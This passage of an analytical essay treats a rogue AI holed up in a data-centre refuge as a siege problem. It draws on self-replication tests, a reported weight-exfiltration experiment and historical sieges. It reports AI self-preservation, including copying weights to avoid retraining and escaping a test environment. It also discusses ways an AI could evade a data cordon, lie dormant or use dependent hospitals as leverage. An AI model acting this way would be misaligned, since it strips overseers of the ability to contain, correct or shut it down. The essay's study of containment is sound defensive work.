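The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused 46 times, and counting those runs as failures lowers its rate to 15 per cent. In a longer test, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India, one after another. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

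The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of a Qwen model that anyone can download. Each target server had one easy flaw and none of the usual defences. The researchers also named the target and supplied servers with the right chips. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding such servers.

A model that can copy itself may not try to. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by the time of its report. But Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control group. So some situations can prompt the behaviour, at least in a test designed to look for it.

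To hold a refuge, an AI would need much more than one successful copy of itself. METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had concluded in February that a full loss of control would require AI systems to combine several abilities over long periods in the real world, which the systems of the time could not do. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so these findings may not hold for later models.

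Developers have loosened their own rules on this point. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI no longer makes a model's release depend on self-replication tests, and Anthropic has dropped self-replication from the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards.

Even if the weights survived elsewhere, capturing the refuge would remove most of the AI's working capacity, which is the besieger's best reason to try. A stored copy can't do anything until someone runs it, and a few chips can't do the work of a large site. A one-megawatt refuge might run thousands of copies at once, while a hijacked server might run one or a handful. Israel similarly hurt Hamas by destroying its workshops and command posts, although many small hiding places remained. This reason will weaken if small models keep improving, since Qwen3.6-27B already runs on a single data-centre chip.

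A captured copy of the AI may also help the search. Investigators could restart it from the same point thousands of times, ask it where it would have sent a backup, and compare the answers. Unlike a human prisoner, who knows only part of the network and remembers what he has already told his interrogators, the copy would start each session with no memory of the earlier ones. It might still lie, and other copies might have changed their plans since they separated from it. Nobody has tried this with a hostile AI in hiding, so its value is a guess.

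### A cordon for data

The cordon around Tora Bora had to stop people on foot, but one around an AI refuge would also have to stop data, and an AI inside might look for ways through. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2026 that one of its models had exploited real software flaws and escaped from an isolated test environment, although the model did not copy its weights.

Copying weights takes time, which gives the besieger one advantage. The larger Qwen model in Air and colleagues' tests takes up about 119 gigabytes. The time needed to send it depends on the speed of the connection:

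| Speed of the link | Time to send 119 gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 16 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 26 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 110 days |
| 1 kilobit per second | 30 years |

A besieger could therefore keep a line open for negotiations without letting the weights out. At one kilobit per second, a message of 1,000 words takes less than a minute. The line would still be risky, because the AI could use a short message to tell a helper outside to start a copy he already had. Compression or a smaller model would also reduce the times in the table.

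At full speed, however, the AI could send out its weights before most governments could meet to decide on a response. Telecommunications companies might have records of how much data had already left the site. If the total was far below the size of the weights, no complete copy could have left over their cables. But a site posing as an ordinary business would send a lot of data every day, and 119 gigabytes spread over several weeks might not stand out.

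The guards would have to search people too, because a pocket-sized memory stick can hold the whole file. At Azovstal, Russian troops screened the evacuees. At an AI refuge, even a technician who was genuinely fleeing might carry a copy without knowing it, so guards would have to keep every phone, disk and laptop that came out. They could do this at one building with a few dozen staff.

The besieger has a clear advantage if the cordon closes before a copy of the AI leaves. Once a copy is out, the search area could be the whole world, and even an internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Vermeer thinks disconnecting the internet exchanges by hand would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and private cables and satellites would remain.

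### Switched off but still there

People use up food and water even when they are asleep, but an AI can make its fuel last longer by running less or shutting down. A site with enough diesel to run at full load for 17 days could instead run for one hour a day for more than a year. If the AI shut down completely, the diesel would last until it spoiled, and the weights could sit on a disk for years.

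Silence is therefore even weaker evidence of surrender than it was at Rafah. The besieger might restore the power, send the troops home and find the system running again a month later. Vermeer raises a related worry about damaging electronics over a wide area, since an AI might recover from backups while people were still without power.

But a system that has switched itself off can't plan, negotiate, direct its allies or repair anything. While it stays off, the refuge is neutralised, like a command post without power. It also needs a timer, a signal from outside or a technician to start it again. The besieger can cut the data links and remove the staff, which leaves the timer and its small battery.

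The besieger can also check for activity more easily than in a tunnel full of people. Heat from the air outlets should reveal a large site that is running, but it might not show if only a small part of the site is running. A single server with one chip might use about a kilowatt, roughly the body heat of ten people, and rock could hide that heat for a long time.

On balance, dormancy helps a besieged AI survive but not achieve anything. Mainly, it means that a besieger can't defeat the AI just by waiting. At Zhawar and Cu Chi, attackers left too early and the defenders reopened the tunnels. An AI's besieger would have to go in and remove or destroy every disk, including any spares on a shelf, before it was safe to leave.

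### Morale and human helpers

The outcome of several sieges depended on the defenders' physical and mental state. Thirst drove fighters out of the tunnels at Rafah, and on Okinawa the strain of waiting under Shuri helped persuade Japanese commanders to order a disastrous attack. An AI would not get hungry or exhausted, and it would have no homesick soldiers to desert. This would help the besieged by removing some of the mistakes human defenders make as well as their weaknesses.

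An AI might still respond to threats. Air and colleagues repeat an old argument that a system trained to pursue long-term goals will do better if it survives, keeps its resources and avoids shutdown. A threat to switch it off might then influence its decisions, even if it felt nothing. In the experiment with Claude 3 Opus, the model acted as though it wanted to avoid retraining, which offers limited support for this argument. However, an AI with a safe copy elsewhere would lose much less if one site were destroyed.

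A refuge that needs technicians, guards or suppliers has all the usual problems of a garrison, because these people get hungry and frightened and may take bribes, as some guards reportedly did at Rafah. The data cordon would add to the pressure on them. Once the AI lost its connection to banks, it could no longer pay its staff, and they would have only its word that their wages were waiting. They also could no longer check what it told them about the outside world.

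Some helpers might stay out of loyalty. In a UK AI Security Institute survey of 2,028 people in the United Kingdom, a third said they had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and 4 per cent did so daily. The institute also studied an online forum for users of Character.AI, a chatbot companion service. When the service broke down on one occasion, posts per hour rose to more than 30 times the average, and many users described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep.

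These people were users of a legal product who wanted it back, and nothing in the findings suggests that they would help an AI that was threatening people. But the findings make it plausible that a few people who worked with a rogue AI every day would take its side. A besieger should offer helpers a safe way out early, before they commit crimes that make them afraid to leave.

### Promises and dependence

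The defenders of Azovstal could hope for a prisoner exchange because Russia and Ukraine could each hold back captives if the other cheated. An AI could make the same kinds of promise as a human commander, but its besiegers would find it harder to check those promises or to punish the AI for breaking them.

The besieger can easily check some promises, by counting trapped staff as the AI releases them or by having engineers carry away the half of its computers it agreed to give up. But the besieger would care most about a promise that the AI has no copies elsewhere, and nobody can prove that. A human commander who breaks his word may also end up in prison, whereas an AI with a hidden copy may lose only the site it was about to lose anyway.

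The AI would also have reason to distrust the besieger, because it could not respond if the government broke the agreement after the AI had switched off its last computer. The two sides might start with small exchanges, such as one day's fuel for the release of ten people, so that neither lost much if the other cheated. This works only while both sides expect another exchange, so it would not protect the AI at the final shutdown.

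A government could offer to store the weights instead of deleting them, perhaps with another country as a guarantor. For an AI that wanted to survive, this would be a little like being taken prisoner, and it would cost the government far less than holding 2,439 soldiers. But the stored file would be a permanent security risk, since anyone who stole it could run the AI again. We can only guess whether any AI would accept such terms or keep to them.

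A rogue AI might not bargain at all. In the crisis exercises that Smith and colleagues describe, the AI never communicated, and the players had to guess its goals to choose a response. They wanted experts who could analyse its "psychology" and work out how to talk to it. A captured copy might help, but negotiators would still have to check each of its claims independently, because the UK AI Security Institute found that the methods that make models more persuasive also tend to make them less accurate.

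The AI's strongest leverage might come from people who depend on it. Suppose a hospital uses the AI to schedule operations and order drugs. The hospital can manage by hand for three days but needs ten to install a replacement. If the besieger cut the AI's data links, the hospital would be without a working system for a week. The besieger would cause this harm without the AI having to carry out a threat. Unlike a captor, who can trade a hostage only once, the AI could use the same threat every day it provided the service.

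The evidence that societies have reached this point is limited. The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let agents carry out transactions themselves, including cryptocurrency transfers. The study classified tools by what they allowed agents to do, so it can't show how much money the agents moved or how much harm a shutdown would do.

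Dependence helps a besieged AI only while the people who rely on it have no substitute. A hospital that keeps paper procedures, or can switch to another company's model within a day, gives the AI little to bargain with. Players in Smith and colleagues' exercises wanted backup systems for essential services for similar reasons. A government has to arrange these backups before the siege, because once it has cut the AI's links, every day spent finding a replacement adds to the pressure to reopen them.

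### Whom time favours

Time usually favours a besieger who can wait, because the garrison uses up supplies it cannot replace. With an AI, the hours before the cordon closes may matter more than the months after it. In Smith and colleagues' scenario, a week passed between the first cyberattack and the news that AI agents were responsible. In Air and colleagues' longest test, each new copy took about 54 minutes. At that pace, one unbroken chain could make nearly 190 copies in a week, though a real chain would probably break much sooner for lack of suitable servers. A slow investigation would still give the AI more time to copy itself.

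Once the data links close, the advantage shifts towards the besieger, provided that no copy of the AI has escaped and the links stay closed. The AI can think and write software as long as it has power, but it can't easily use the results outside. Air and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that continued, the besieger's own AI tools could handle tasks eight times as long after a year. The AI in the refuge might improve itself too, but only on the chips it already has.

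Waiting would still be dangerous if the AI had a government or a group of robots working for it inside the cordon. They could dig new exits, build defences or prepare an attack, and the besieger might not see much of this from above. A long siege also gives outside supporters time to organise and tired governments a reason to settle.

If a copy has already escaped, the same months help the AI. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6 per cent of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. Models that fit on cheap hardware are improving as well, so an escaped copy would probably find more machines that could run it each year. The besieger would then have to divide its specialists between guarding a silent building that it could not safely leave and searching for the copy, which might take them across several countries.
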